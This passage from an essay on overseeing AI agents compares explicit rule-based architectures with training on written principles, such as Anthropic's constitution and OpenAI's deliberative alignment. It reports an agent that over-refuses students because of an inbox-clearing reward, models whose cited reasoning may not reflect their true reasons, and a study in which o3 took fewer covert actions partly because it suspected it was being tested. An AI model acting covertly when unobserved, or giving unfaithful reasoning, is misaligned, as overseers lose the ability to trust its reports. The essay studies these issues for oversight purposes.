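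The agent still refuses mostly students, and each refusal complies with this agenda. If the agent could have offered a student a slot the following week instead, the agenda permitted that too, and a reward for clearing the inbox may have favoured refusal. She learns from the pattern that she had been relying on a commitment she never wrote down, that her own students come before journalists. Inspection can also show that the agent says yes too often. Every colleague who received an unpublished manuscript may have had a good reason to ask for it, but after half a dozen such favours the manuscript is hardly confidential.

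She could now add a rule that gives students priority, but it would apply to one decision at a time, and a student's request should not always displace an earlier appointment. She objects to the accumulation of refusals, so the agent needs to consider the running count when it decides. A trigger such as "if you have declined two students this week, ask me about the next one" would do this. Baum and colleagues include signs of gradual drift among the possible triggers.

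For this cycle to work, they argue, the technology must meet three demands. *Articulability* means that the overseer can express the agenda as reasons that can be combined, qualified and overridden. A closed list of rules or a hidden optimisation target fails this demand, even if the agent behaves correctly in each case. *Inspectability* means that the agent keeps enough of its reasoning for her to compare its actions with the agenda, both individually and in bulk, but no more than a person can read. *Modifiability* means that she can change a single consideration and rely on the change taking effect before she next inspects the agent. A system that needs complete retraining after every revision fails this demand.

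Dargasz's agent does well on articulability because its reasons are a short, ordered list of rules. Its results on modifiability are mixed. Anyone can add a rule in seconds, but the agent must also learn to comply with it. If it learns late that it should rescue people, it needs only a new rescue network. If it learns late that it should not push people, it needs a new prediction network, and its delivery network must relearn its routes.

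Perhaps no current system meets all three demands. Baum and colleagues accept that, if so, people should postpone high-risk uses of AI agents rather than relax the demands. The research leader could probably use an agent that doesn't meet them all, since she can apologise to her students and rearrange her week if it makes a mistake, but a hospital could not easily undo a month of bad bed allocations.

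### Training on written principles

By contrast, developers of large language models mostly write principles in ordinary language, explain the reasons for them, and train the model on the result.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly favours judgement over fixed rules. It gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that would not benefit the person. Such a model might learn more generally to put protecting itself ahead of meeting people's needs. If the developer explains what the advice is for, the model may instead learn when it is useful. The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. The model is supposed to treat these as limits on what it may consider, not as reasons to weigh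 against others. This resembles the Saarbrücken filter, except that only training keeps the limits in place inside the model.

OpenAI's version, which Melody Guan and colleagues described in December 2024, is called deliberative alignment. A model first receives requests with the relevant safety policies and writes out reasoning that refers to the policies before it answers. A second model grades the results. The developers then delete the policies from the requests and train the model on the best examples, so that it learns to recall the policies by itself. During later reinforcement learning, the developers give the grader the policies and the answers but not the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to write reasoning that only looks good.

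This route has a large advantage in noticing reasons. Dargasz's agent received the morally relevant facts as labels, but hospital records do not reliably label every promise. A language model can often find the promise in a doctor's note. It may also respond sensibly to a reason that nobody wrote down. An agent limited to the research leader's rules might file away the stranger's message from the flooded house, while a model trained on explained principles would probably recognise an emergency.

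It is weaker on faithfulness. Under the constitution, the model's written reasoning should reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour, but this requirement does not ensure that it will, and tests of stated reasons have found many failures. Jahn and colleagues similarly argue that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method, relies on black-box reasoning and has no transparent way of justifying its results. In deliberative alignment, the first round of training selects reasoning that cites the policies, so the model may learn to cite them whether or not they determine its answer, much as a component trained on doctors' notes learns to write "we had promised him the bed". Unlike that component, the model writes its reasoning before it answers, so the citation could at least influence the choice.

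In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to train o3, an older model, not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. The model may therefore act covertly more often when it doesn't think it is being tested.

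The explicit route can guarantee that an agent follows its binding rules and that its log records them accurately, but only if the labels are right and the agent correctly judges which actions comply with a rule. Dargasz's experiment with the bridges shows how much depends on the second condition. The learned route provides only evidence from tests. A model's trained principles are also harder to revise, since changing them means training the model again. A hospital can write its own agenda into the model's instructions in a few minutes, but then has to test whether the model follows it.

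A hospital could combine the two routes, and the architecture of Jahn and colleagues allows this. A language model would extract the facts from the records, the moral module would apply the hospital's rules to them, and the guard would check the resulting allocation. The language model could still miss a promise on page 31 of A's file. The moral module's log would then accurately show that no promise rule applied, and B would get the bed. The doctor could find the mistake by reading page 31, which is much easier than working out how much weight a trained model gave to the promise.
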